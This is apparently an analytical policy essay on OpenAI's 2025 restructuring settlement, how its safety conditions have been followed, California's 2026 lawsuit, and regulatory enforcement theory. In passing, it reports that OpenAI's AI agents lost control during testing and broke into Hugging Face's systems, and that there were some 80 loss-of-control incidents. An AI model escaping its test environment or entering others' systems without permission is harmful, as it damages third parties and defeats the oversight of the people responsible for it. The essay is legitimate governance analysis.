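In return, the nonprofit has money it can use now. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) calls it one of the best-endowed charities in the world. By September 2026, the nonprofit's stake was worth close to $200 billion. It had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year, which is about 0.5% of the stake's value, compared with the 5% that private foundations must spend.

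The loss of management control is harder to value. The old board had the power to overrule the company on anything, including lobbying and prices. But when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, he quickly returned. If that showed the board couldn't use its full powers against employees and investors, the public lost less in 2025 than the legal documents suggest.

### Has OpenAI kept the conditions?

The best evidence that the safety committee does something is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He also said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

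Not For Private Gain (2026) finds the testimony encouraging, but notes that outsiders don't know when or why the committee stepped in. The committee has had these powers since September 2024, so some of the delays may have come before the settlement, and later ones might have happened without it. The public learned of the delays only because Musk had refused to settle, since nothing the states had required OpenAI to publish by then would have revealed them.

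OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano as the second nonprofit-only director in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He has the safety expertise that Not For Private Gain called for. But he and Kolter are two of the nonprofit's 11 directors, and the other nine also sit on the company's board.

Shortly before that appointment, Not For Private Gain had rated OpenAI's compliance with each condition.

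| Rating | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California, committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general, notice of major changes |
| Partly compliant or uncertain | 2 | Protection of teenagers, committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions, resources for the nonprofit, majority of independent directors |
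| Too early to say | 2 | Second nonprofit-only director, annual report |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that there was no public sign of a breach. A group that opposed the restructuring could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the conditions, but it found no clear violation of any. The attorneys general can see more than the public, because OpenAI has to give them the contract that defines the committee's approval rights.

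One potential breach is that the nonprofit may have no staff overseeing the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any, although the nonprofit has hired people to make grants. The committee's members are part-time directors supervising a company with thousands of employees. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

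But California's memorandum requires the company to provide, free of charge, whatever staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and lets the nonprofit's board settle any disagreement over what is needed. If the committee has no staff, that is probably because the board hasn't insisted on any. That would be a failure of the people who sit on both boards, and the condition can't correct their failure because it relies on their judgment.

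The requirement for a majority of independent directors has a similar weakness, since the company's board decides who counts as independent. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the settlement. Outsiders might therefore want someone other than the board to judge independence, though the shareholdings don't prove that the contract was bad for OpenAI.

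The annual report had not appeared by early September 2026, and there was no news of it by late November, more than a year after the restructuring. OpenAI may have published it without attracting attention. The memorandum also sets no date beyond "at least annually", so the company could argue that it has until the end of the year. If it hasn't published the report by then, it will have broken one of the few conditions that the public can check.

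### The Frontier Governance Framework

None of the 20 conditions requires OpenAI to keep a particular safety framework. OpenAI's main framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company published a second, narrower one, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the second framework.

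According to Not For Private Gain, several promises appear only in the older document:

- OpenAI will stop developing a model further if it reaches a "critical" level of capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research.
- It will work with outside groups to test models and safeguards. In the newer framework it says only that it "may" seek outside input.
- The rules apply to models that OpenAI uses internally. The newer framework mostly covers models it has released.

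OpenAI can still follow the older framework, and sometimes has. It paused some training and testing in August when its model GPT-6 Astra approached the critical level for hacking. But OpenAI also committed in the framework to updating it before any model reached that level. In September, two weeks after promising an update, it classified Astra as critical without having made one.

SB 53 may have encouraged OpenAI to write the narrower document. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less in the document it enforces. The settlement could have offset this by naming the Preparedness Framework as a minimum. Instead, it relies on the safety committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety practices and could presumably have objected to the new framework, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did.

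OpenAI may not have followed even the narrower framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that The Midas Project claimed OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

### The July attack and California's suit

OpenAI learned that its own AI agents were behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

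Decisions about how to test a dangerous model are safety decisions, so the company's directors had to consider only the mission when making them. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required", and some of the company's monitoring did not run on those tests. The company may have put speed ahead of the mission, or people who cared about safety may have misjudged the danger, a mistake that a rule about directors' motives can't prevent.

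The models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and it is unclear how closely the committee oversees models at that stage. Its authority covers model development, but its most explicit power is to halt a release, and the delays Kolter described seem to have come at the review before release. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack, but not whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

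On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company, OpenAI Group PBC. He alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and by letting its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. He also alleges that unsafe testing is a *public nuisance*, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

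California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

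The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, two defendants would owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each of a million misled customers counted as one, they would owe $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would reduce risk more than a $400,000 penalty would.

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK notes that the 80 incidents are losses of control that OpenAI reported during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

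The California Attorney General's complaint also accuses OpenAI of "stonewalling" by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the state's subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October. Both may be right, because the complaint mentions more than one subpoena. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with the Attorney General's Office. He also pointed to technical and independent reports the company had published, according to the Associated Press.

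These descriptions are compatible, since OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack and the state's complaint is mainly about incidents the company has not described. A court will have to decide whether OpenAI owed the state more information.

No court has ruled on any of the allegations. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) describes the latest development to attract coverage, a newsletter in which Bonta explained why he had sued. No formal answer from OpenAI or hearing had been reported by 23 November.

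### Compared with the first proposal

The settlement is better for the public than what OpenAI proposed in December 2024. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have had no say over safety, and the attorneys general would have had almost no authority over the company. Not For Private Gain, which thinks OpenAI should not have restructured at all, still called the result a substantial improvement.

Comparing the settlement with OpenAI's opening proposal makes it look better than it was, because OpenAI chose that proposal. A company that expects to bargain can ask for more than it needs, then give some up. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this deliberately, but officials who measure success against a company's opening demand will look successful whenever that demand was extreme. Compared with the previous structure, the settlement gave the nonprofit more money and the attorneys general regular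 meetings, while the public lost the profit caps and most of the nonprofit's control.

Several of the safety conditions also preserved existing arrangements. The committee already existed, Kolter chaired it, and the memorandum describes its approval right as "consistent with current practice". Preserving these arrangements had some value, since OpenAI had proposed a structure without them, but it can't have made the company safer than it was before October 2025.

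### Compared with a refusal

If the attorneys general had refused, OpenAI could have kept its old structure or fought them in court. Whether settling was better than fighting depends on how likely the states were to win and what would have happened if they lost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old structure is worth 1 to the public, the settlement 0.5 and the first proposal 0, and that going to court subtracts 0.1 whatever the outcome. If the first proposal would have gone ahead after the states lost in court, they should have refused to settle only if their chance of winning was above 60%. But OpenAI had publicly promised in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. If it would have kept that promise after winning in court, and the result was worth 0.3, the states should have refused to settle if their chance of winning was above about 43%.

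A refusal might also have slowed OpenAI by limiting how much money it could raise. OpenAI might then have trained its most dangerous models later, although rivals could have taken its place. For an outsider who thinks speed is the main source of risk, this is the best argument for refusing, because no condition in the settlement limits how fast OpenAI can grow.

It is harder to argue that a refusal would have prevented the July attack. OpenAI's old board had more power, but nearly the same people sat on it, and the same committee oversaw safety. No evidence suggests that they would have supervised testing more closely under the old structure.

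California also had financial reasons not to refuse. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. The later suit is some evidence that California was still willing to confront OpenAI, but by then the attack had made doing so much easier to justify.

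### Compared with a stricter deal

Some stricter conditions would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Restoring the profit caps would have driven off investors, and Not For Private Gain accepts that nonprofit control of AGI may be hard to reconcile with a public share offering. OpenAI might have gone to court over either condition.

The attorneys general could have required other conditions without threatening the $6.6 billion investment, such as a paid staff for the safety committee, a majority of nonprofit-only directors on that committee, or prompt reports of serious incidents. They could probably have obtained at least some of these, because they had a strong position while the investors were waiting.

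The most serious omission seems to be a duty to report incidents. California's memorandum gives the state a right to documents about a proposed change in the company's ownership or control, but no similar right when OpenAI loses control of its AI agents. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" for its regular meetings with the state, and a lawyer could argue that this covers such incidents. But the phrase is vague, and the state ended up using subpoenas.

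After the attack, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. This doesn't show that it would have accepted these requirements in October 2025, because it made the request after a public embarrassment, and a change to SB 53 would bind its rivals too.

### Did the conditions help California sue?

California's suit rests on laws that apply to any business, and the state could have brought both claims even if it had never made a deal with OpenAI. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that eight states that had no part in the settlement sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their own consumer-protection laws. Those suits mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users, and no court has tested their allegations either.

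The settlement left California free to take other legal action against OpenAI. Under its terms, it has no effect on any other litigation, and the attorney general "reserves all rights". That freedom was probably worth more to the state than some of the conditions, since a company in OpenAI's position might have asked for a promise not to sue over its safety practices.

OpenAI's public statements seem to have been more useful to California than its private promises. The state alleges that the company misleadingly assured people that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. If a court agrees, OpenAI could be penalized for assurances that seemed to carry no consequences when it made them. Consumer law can thus make a developer's stated goals more informative, though it may also lead developers to say less.

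The conditions could still help in a different case. Because the nonprofit kept its power over safety decisions, the attorneys general can ask whether its directors used that power as their duties require. Under OpenAI's first proposal, the nonprofit would not have had that power. The memorandum also makes California's non-objection conditional on OpenAI having given it complete and accurate information in 2025. If OpenAI did not, California could argue that the non-objection no longer holds. But a judge would be reluctant to undo a restructuring after investors have relied on it for a year.

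The conditions may next come into use when OpenAI offers shares to the public. If the offering would weaken the nonprofit's special shares, California must get 21 days' notice and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. That is a short time to examine one of the largest share offerings in history, but the original plan would have given the state no special right to notice.

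## How can a concession be made to depend on conduct?

California and Delaware gave up their objection to OpenAI's restructuring all at once, and they can't easily raise it again. Regulators in other industries often make concessions that last only as long as the company behaves well. For example, an inspector may overlook a factory's trivial violations as long as the factory keeps fixing the serious ones.

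### The enforcement game

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, modeled this arrangement as a repeated game. In each round, a firm complies or evades and an agency enforces leniently or strictly, without either knowing what the other is about to do. Scholz based his example loosely on two pollution cases in California. In one, the firm and the agency agreed on a production change that cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have, at lower cost. In the other, the firm fought the agency for years, then installed the smallest legal device and ran it as little as it could.

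The table shows how much pollution the agency prevents each year and what the firm pays. Scholz estimated or invented the figures.

| | Lenient enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If they meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency prevents 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. So the firm evades and the agency is strict, which prevents 75 tons and costs the firm $3 million, although both would prefer to prevent 100 tons at a cost of $2 million.

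If the agency and the firm meet repeatedly, the agency can play *tit for tat*, starting out lenient and being strict only after a round in which the firm evaded. The firm's response depends on how much weight it gives the next round, which reflects both ordinary discounting and the chance that there will be a next round. With these payoffs, the firm does best by complying if that weight is above 0.5. Scholz thought 0.8 was typical of an industrial company. At that weight, always complying costs the firm $10 million in present value and always evading costs $13 million.

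In another example, Scholz found that letting cooperative firms use methods that cost 10% less than those the rules require reduced the weight they must place on future payoffs from 0.67 to 0.23, so even fairly short-sighted firms would comply. But the agency has to keep its side of the bargain too. If it raises its demands each time cooperative firms meet them, the firms have no reason to keep cooperating. Similarly, a regulator that responds to each of an AI developer's voluntary disclosures with a new demand can expect fewer disclosures.

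### How likely must detection be?

In the basic game the agency always learns what the firm did. An outsider often doesn't know what an AI developer did, so the chance of detection matters. Suppose a developer gains g by cutting a corner, such as skipping a safety test, and the outsider catches it with probability m. Continued leniency is worth b per year to the developer, and δ is the weight it gives next year compared with this one. If the outsider withdraws leniency forever after catching a breach, the developer loses δb + δ²b + δ³b and so on, which adds up to δb/(1 − δ). It complies if

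g ≤ m × δb / (1 − δ).

With g = 1, b = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the future leniency is worth 4.5, so the outsider has to catch about 22% of breaches. If δ is 0.5, the future leniency is worth 0.5, so the developer gains more by cutting the corner than it could lose, even if the outsider catches every breach.

Withdrawing leniency forever is harsher than tit for tat. Scholz calls it a *trigger strategy* and objects that a firm on a permanent blacklist has no reason to reform. But an outsider that forgives sooner has to catch more breaches. δ is still 0.9 in the table.

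| Leniency withdrawn for | Share of breaches the outsider must catch |
|---|---|
| 2 years | No rate is enough |
| 3 years | 82% |
| 5 years | 54% |
| 10 years | 34% |
| Forever | 22% |

An outsider can forgive quickly if it also imposes an immediate penalty. With a fine of 2 and a three-year withdrawal, it needs to catch only 31% of breaches.

Slow detection has much the same effect as a low weight on the future. Scholz treats a round as lasting until the agency knows what the firm did. Suppose a developer gives next year a weight of 0.7 and faces the payoffs in the pollution example. If the agency learns of breaches within a year, the developer complies, because 0.7 is above the example's threshold of 0.5. If the agency needs two years, the weight falls to 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) and the developer evades.

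### A developer that expects to be beyond sanction

A developer may expect to become so rich, or so important to the government, that nobody will be able to punish it. Such a developer gives less weight to the future, because it expects not to need leniency by then. The table starts from a weight of 0.9 and assumes that leniency ends forever after a detected breach.

| Yearly chance of passing beyond sanction | Weight on next year | Share of breaches the outsider must catch |
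|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 22% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 47% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 78% |
| 30% | 0.63 | No rate is enough |

With these numbers, conditional leniency stops working if the yearly chance of escape exceeds 26%. A developer acts on its own estimate of that chance, so a company whose managers believe they will have superhuman AI within three years may behave as though it were about to escape, even if they are wrong.

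The problem is worse if both sides know when the developer will escape outside control. In the final year it has no future leniency to lose, so it cuts corners. Both sides can foresee this, so cooperation also breaks down the year before and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier year, as in the chain-store paradox. Outsiders then need something that works immediately, such as the power to halt a training run.

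### Persuasion first

*Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, by the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, gives much the same advice as Scholz but starts from a different view of companies. Braithwaite developed the theory of *responsive regulation*, later with the legal scholar Ian Ayres. He thinks that most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, and that the same executive can be public-spirited one day and care only about profit the next. When executives care only about profit, they will exploit a regulator that relies on persuasion. A regulator that punishes first will offend those who meant to comply, and its inspectors will spend their time in court.

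John Braithwaite therefore recommends an *enforcement pyramid*. The regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks civil penalties, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the company's license. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007), Valerie Braithwaite adds that the regulator should return to milder measures once the company cooperates. Most cases should be resolved by persuasion, because companies know the penalties will escalate if they don't cooperate.

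Intermediate sanctions matter because a single drastic sanction is a weak threat. John Braithwaite gives the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. It can use that power only after an extraordinary offense, so stations have little reason to fear punishment for ordinary ones. A state that could only shut an AI developer down would have the same problem.

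There is less evidence for the pyramid than its popularity suggests. One group in a classification of 96 Australian agencies had enormous powers but almost never used them. Braithwaite speculated that these powers made the agencies' gentle approach possible, but acknowledged that the data couldn't show how effective the agencies were. An agency may also leave its powers unused because it has grown too close to the industry it regulates.

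*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) proposes that the strategy succeeds only where regulators can bring the law into line with what the people they regulate think is right. AI developers employ many people who worry about safety. A penalty for breaking a testing rule will strengthen these employees' position inside the company if they think the rule is sensible, but it may unite them with their managers against the regulator if they think the rule is pointless paperwork.

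Braithwaite also argues, in *Rewards and Regulation* (Braithwaite, 2002), that companies tend to game a regulator's rewards and that punishment is more useful. For example, a developer offered an exemption for passing a safety test might train its model specifically to pass that test. The formula above gives the same result whether an outsider grants leniency as a reward or starts with leniency and withdraws it as a punishment. In practice, starting with leniency is probably better, because the developer has fewer occasions to bargain over what it has earned.

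Starting with persuasion makes sense only if everyone can survive the first violation. A regulator can reasonably begin with a letter when a safety report is late. It should begin with a much more severe sanction when a developer has trained a dangerous model without securing it, because it may not get another chance to act.

### Osgood's small steps

Tit for tat can leave two sides stuck after a quarrel, each answering the other's last hostile move. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed *graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction*, or GRIT, as a way out of the nuclear arms race. One side says it wants to reduce tension and then makes a series of small concessions. It announces each one in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites the other side to respond, but doesn't wait for it to do so. Throughout, it keeps enough strength to defend itself, and it retaliates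 in proportion if the other side takes advantage.

Each step is a unilateral concession, so it is appeasement in the narrow sense. Osgood's safeguard is to keep the steps too small to shift the balance of power. If the other side ignores the first few, the outsider has lost little and has evidence that the other side may not reciprocate.

Psychologists tested GRIT with the prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as Scholz's. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds against a programmed opponent they believed was a person. The opponent followed one of four strategies. Under GRIT, it stated its general intention, announced its choices honestly and sometimes retaliated when exploited. The other strategies included tit for tat and a competitive one that used the announcements to deceive. Both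 groups and individuals cooperated more with GRIT than with the other strategies, but each strategy was tested on only about eight groups and eight individuals.

In a similar experiment, 96 people faced a simulated player that either cooperated half the time or switched to GRIT after ten rounds. People cooperated more with the GRIT player even when they chose second and could have exploited it. Another experiment, with 120 people, found that adding tit for tat to GRIT brought no further benefit. The role of retaliation is less clear. In one experiment, people cooperated more at first with an opponent that had earlier responded to their penalties with penalties of its own. That effect faded, perhaps because the opponent then did nothing when they exploited its promises.

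Participants in these experiments played for points in a game, and none grew stronger from one round to the next. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether GRIT would work on a developer that uses each concession to gain power. They are more relevant to disputes that have become hostile without either side wanting it. For example, California could announce that it will narrow one of its document demands, invite OpenAI to hand over a set of incident reports, and continue its lawsuit in the meantime.

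### Responsible Care: leniency without penalties

Chemical companies in the United States had a bad reputation in the 1980s, mainly because of the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989, the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a program with six codes and more than 100 recommended practices. Members had to adopt it, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress.

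The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* examined the results in 2000. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Outsiders who gave members credit for joining, such as investment funds that favored responsible companies, were therefore making a concession with almost no conditions.

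King and Lenox used the emissions reports that federal law requires of factories, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members after 1990, although this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so someone who looked only at members' progress could have credited the program with an improvement that was happening anyway.

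Members may have looked worse partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study that tried to correct for the kind of firm that joins, found a larger effect in the same direction. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the program. For comparison, it estimated the average yearly reduction across all plants at 4%. One explanation is that membership protected firms from public pressure, so they made less effort.

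The industry replied to King and Lenox's findings with a statement, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the program had replaced its old codes and added a security program with outside verification. From 2005 all members had to obtain third-party certification, which can confirm that a company has a management system even if the company pollutes no less than before. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a study of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found no discernible effect on emissions on average.

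The nuclear power industry did better with a similar program. It also had its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but that body could pass its findings to the federal regulator. According to King and Lenox, it did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial checks on compliance and outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, among the features that successful programs share.

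The White House Accord resembles Responsible Care more than the nuclear program. Each signatory chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board, and no regulator receives the findings. Two differences make it hard to apply the numbers to AI. The Accord has only six members, and the public already watches them closely, so a careless company can't go unnoticed as it could among 160 chemical firms. But King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was failing only by using emissions data that factories were legally required to report, and nobody has comparable data on how safely developers train and test their models.

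### Boeing: leniency with conditions

US prosecutors gave Boeing a concession with written conditions, backed by a criminal charge. After crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator about the plane's flight-control software. Under a *deferred prosecution agreement* of January 2021, prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its program for preventing and detecting fraud. Boeing also agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, but only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Boeing reported on its own progress, without an independent monitor.

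On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to put the promised program into practice. In July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept an independent monitor. A judge rejected that deal in December, partly because of a clause about considering diversity when choosing the monitor.

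The Justice Department, by then under a new administration, gave up the guilty plea in May 2025. Boeing instead agreed to pay the second penalty, put $444.5 million more into a fund for the victims' families, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and hire a consultant in place of the monitor. The judge disagreed that dismissal was in the public interest, but he dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, so Boeing was never convicted.

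The prosecutors' threat had some force, since they did declare a breach and Boeing paid as a result. But they announced the breach only after a blowout drew attention to the company, and a year later they settled for another lenient agreement. The blowout was not the breach they alleged, and nobody can say whether a monitor would have prevented it. A monitor would at least have given prosecutors a source of information other than Boeing.

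The Federal Aviation Administration acted faster and with smaller sanctions. It grounded similar planes the day after the blowout, and within weeks it capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, after reviewing Boeing's safety work. This is close to what Braithwaite recommends, because the cap hurt Boeing every month, the regulator could adjust it without going to court, and Boeing could get it raised by improving safety.

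An AI regulator could copy this by limiting the size of training runs or the number of customers who may use a new model, and raising the limit after inspections. But AI regulation is currently weaker than the regulation Boeing faces. Aviation has professional accident investigators and a regulator that certifies each type of plane. Plane accidents are also hard to miss, whereas a developer can lose control of a model during testing without the public hearing about it.

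### Will the outsider carry out its threat?

Boeing's case supports the common objection that the outsider may not withdraw a conditional concession. By the time a developer breaks its word, the government may depend on its models, or a state's budget may depend on the taxes it pays. The officials who made the deal may also be reluctant to admit it failed.

If c is the probability that the outsider reverses the concession after catching a breach, the condition for compliance becomes

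g ≤ m × c × δb / (1 − δ).

In the original example, the outsider had to catch 22% of breaches when everyone believed the threat. If the developer thinks there is only a 50% chance of reversal, the outsider has to catch 44%. If it thinks the chance is 20%, even catching every breach isn't enough. Better monitoring can therefore make up for only some doubt about the outsider's resolve.

An outsider can make its threat to withdraw a concession more believable by threatening to withdraw only part of it. Suppose that withdrawing the whole concession would hurt the developer by 10 and the outsider by 3, and that deterring later breaches this way would be worth 2 to the outsider. The outsider won't do it, because it would lose more than it gained, and the developer knows this. If the outsider can instead withdraw a fifth of the concession, this would hurt the developer by 2 and the outsider by 0.6.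 If it also deterred enough breaches to be worth 1 to the outsider, the outsider would gain by carrying out the threat, so the developer would have reason to believe it.

Outsiders can also let someone else decide whether to withdraw a concession, such as a court enforcing a contract or an agency with no stake in the state's tax revenue. Neither depends on the developer's goodwill, but courts are slow and legislators can overrule an agency. An outsider that doubts it would follow through should ask for more in advance and rely less on being able to withdraw the concession later.

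### Make breaches visible

These models and cases suggest five rules for conditional concessions. The most important is that the outsider must be able to see a breach, since no threat works when m is close to zero.

Two recent AI measures address this. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a company instead of relying on what it publishes. Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, requires audits. Embedded evaluators should be better at catching problems during training, when a yearly audit might come too late. But unlike the legally required audits, their access is voluntary, so a company can withdraw it, probably when they have found something it dislikes.

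Audits and evaluators would work better together. If audits caught 15% of breaches and evaluators independently caught 10%, outsiders would learn of 23.5% (1 − 0.85 × 0.9), just above the 22% needed in the example, which neither would reach alone. The combination works only if auditors and evaluators report breaches to someone who can withdraw the concession. Responsible Care's experience with certification suggests that checking procedures may change nothing, so they should also examine results, such as whether safeguards stop a model from leaving its test environment.

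Scholz noticed that closer monitoring makes cooperation less attractive, because freedom from close supervision is part of what a cooperative firm gains from leniency. If evaluators lower the yearly value of leniency from 0.5 to 0.4, the outsider has to catch 28% of breaches instead of 22%. A regulator that gains better monitoring could compensate developers by cutting paperwork that is no longer needed as a result.

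### Let the concession expire, not the threat

Under Boeing's agreement, the company's obligations and the threat of prosecution were due to end after three years, while the leniency would have been permanent, so Boeing only had to wait. If the concession expires instead, the developer has to keep earning it, and an outsider that has become timid or distracted can withdraw it by doing nothing.

The European Commission followed this rule when it promised to treat signatories of its code of practice as acting in good faith for one year only. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act did too, since its freeze on state laws would have ended after three years. The draft is less reassuring if developers expect to be much more powerful by then, because they could press Congress to extend the freeze from a stronger position than they had in 2026.

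A short term also has disadvantages. A developer won't invest much on the basis of a permission that may end in a year, and each renewal gives it another chance to lobby. The best term is probably a little longer than the outsider needs to find out whether the developer has kept its promises.

### Keep something to take back

The b in the formula is the value of leniency that the developer has yet to receive. An outsider who grants all the leniency at the start has none left to withdraw. If most of the value comes on the first day, so that b falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the future leniency is worth only 0.9 in total, and the developer gains more by cutting the corner, however good the monitoring is.

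OpenAI's restructuring was a concession that depended little on later conduct, because the company got most of what it wanted when the attorneys general agreed not to object. The attorneys general could have kept more leverage by approving the change in stages, for example by allowing a first sale of shares and making later sales depend on an inspection. Investors might then have demanded better terms in return for the uncertainty.

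The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties does somewhat better. The duties will apply on fixed dates unless legislators act again, so companies that want another delay have an incentive to behave well until then. But every company gets the same 16 months regardless of its conduct, and the EU can't shorten the period for a single offender. A conditional version would have given extra time only to companies that reported progress or accepted inspections.

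### Fix the penalties in advance

A penalty deters a breach only if the fine the developer expects, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is larger than the gain. Suppose regulators catch one breach in five. A fine of $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation of a developer's framework, then deters only breaches worth less than $200,000 to the developer. The House draft's fine of $1 million per day would deter breaches worth up to $20 million if they lasted 100 days. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. That would deter breaches worth up to $120 million if the company expected to be fined the full amount.

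Setting only maximum fines doesn't follow Braithwaite's advice, because it leaves the lesser penalties unclear. A regulator could publish a schedule of penalties in advance, with a warning for a late report, a fine for a missing one, and a halt to new releases for a false one. Developers would know what to expect, and officials would find it harder to excuse a favored company. But a rich developer might treat a known fine as the price of breaking the rules, so the harshest penalty has to be one that money can't settle, such as a ban on releasing a model.

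Penalties should also leave developers better off reporting a breach than hiding it. In the first example, a developer that loses all future leniency loses 4.5. If it has a 20% chance of being caught, it loses 0.9 on average by hiding a breach, so it will hide the breach if the penalty for reporting it is higher than that. A penalty of 0.5 for a reported breach and 4.5 for a hidden one that is discovered would give it a reason to report. But if the penalty for reported breaches is too low, the developer may commit breaches it would otherwise have avoided and then report them.

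### Reopen the deal when goals change

A developer can undermine a concession by changing its goals, even if it breaks no condition. If it becomes more tolerant of risk or decides that speed matters more, g goes up and the old detection rate may no longer be enough. With g = 1.5 instead of 1, the outsider has to catch 33% of breaches. An outsider should require notice before a developer weakens its stated goals, and reserve the right to reconsider the concession.

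California's rules only partly make concessions depend on a developer's conduct. SB 53 requires developers to publish a changed framework and a justification within thirty days, by which time the change may already have taken effect. The state's agreement with OpenAI requires advance notice of changes in control but not of changes in safety policy. California gained no contractual right to reopen the deal when OpenAI published a second framework narrower than its first.

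When a developer gives notice of a change, the outsider should review it rather than automatically impose a penalty. Some revisions correct mistakes, and a developer that lost a concession whenever it changed a sentence would write promises vague enough never to need changing. The outsider could ask for advance notice of all changes except those that only strengthen a commitment. In an emergency, a developer might have to change its rules at once, so the agreement could allow it to act first and give its reasons within a few days.

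## Should safety advocates work with developers or oppose them?

Safety advocates can offer or withhold their labor, money and approval, but they can't fine a developer or revoke its license. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about dangerous AI, and attracted staff and investors who shared that worry. Advocates still disagree about whether helping these companies made AI safer.

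### The case for cooperation

Supporters of cooperation usually assume that someone will build powerful AI whether or not they help, so they want influence over whoever does. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about AI risk, made an early version of this argument in *OpenAI general support* (2017). It expected leading companies to be essential for safety research, for making the subject respectable and for shaping policy. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be "an extraordinarily important organization" with far more influence than groups that worked only on risk.

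Working inside a company can also improve safety research. Researchers there can experiment on the newest models, with more computing power than universities can usually afford.

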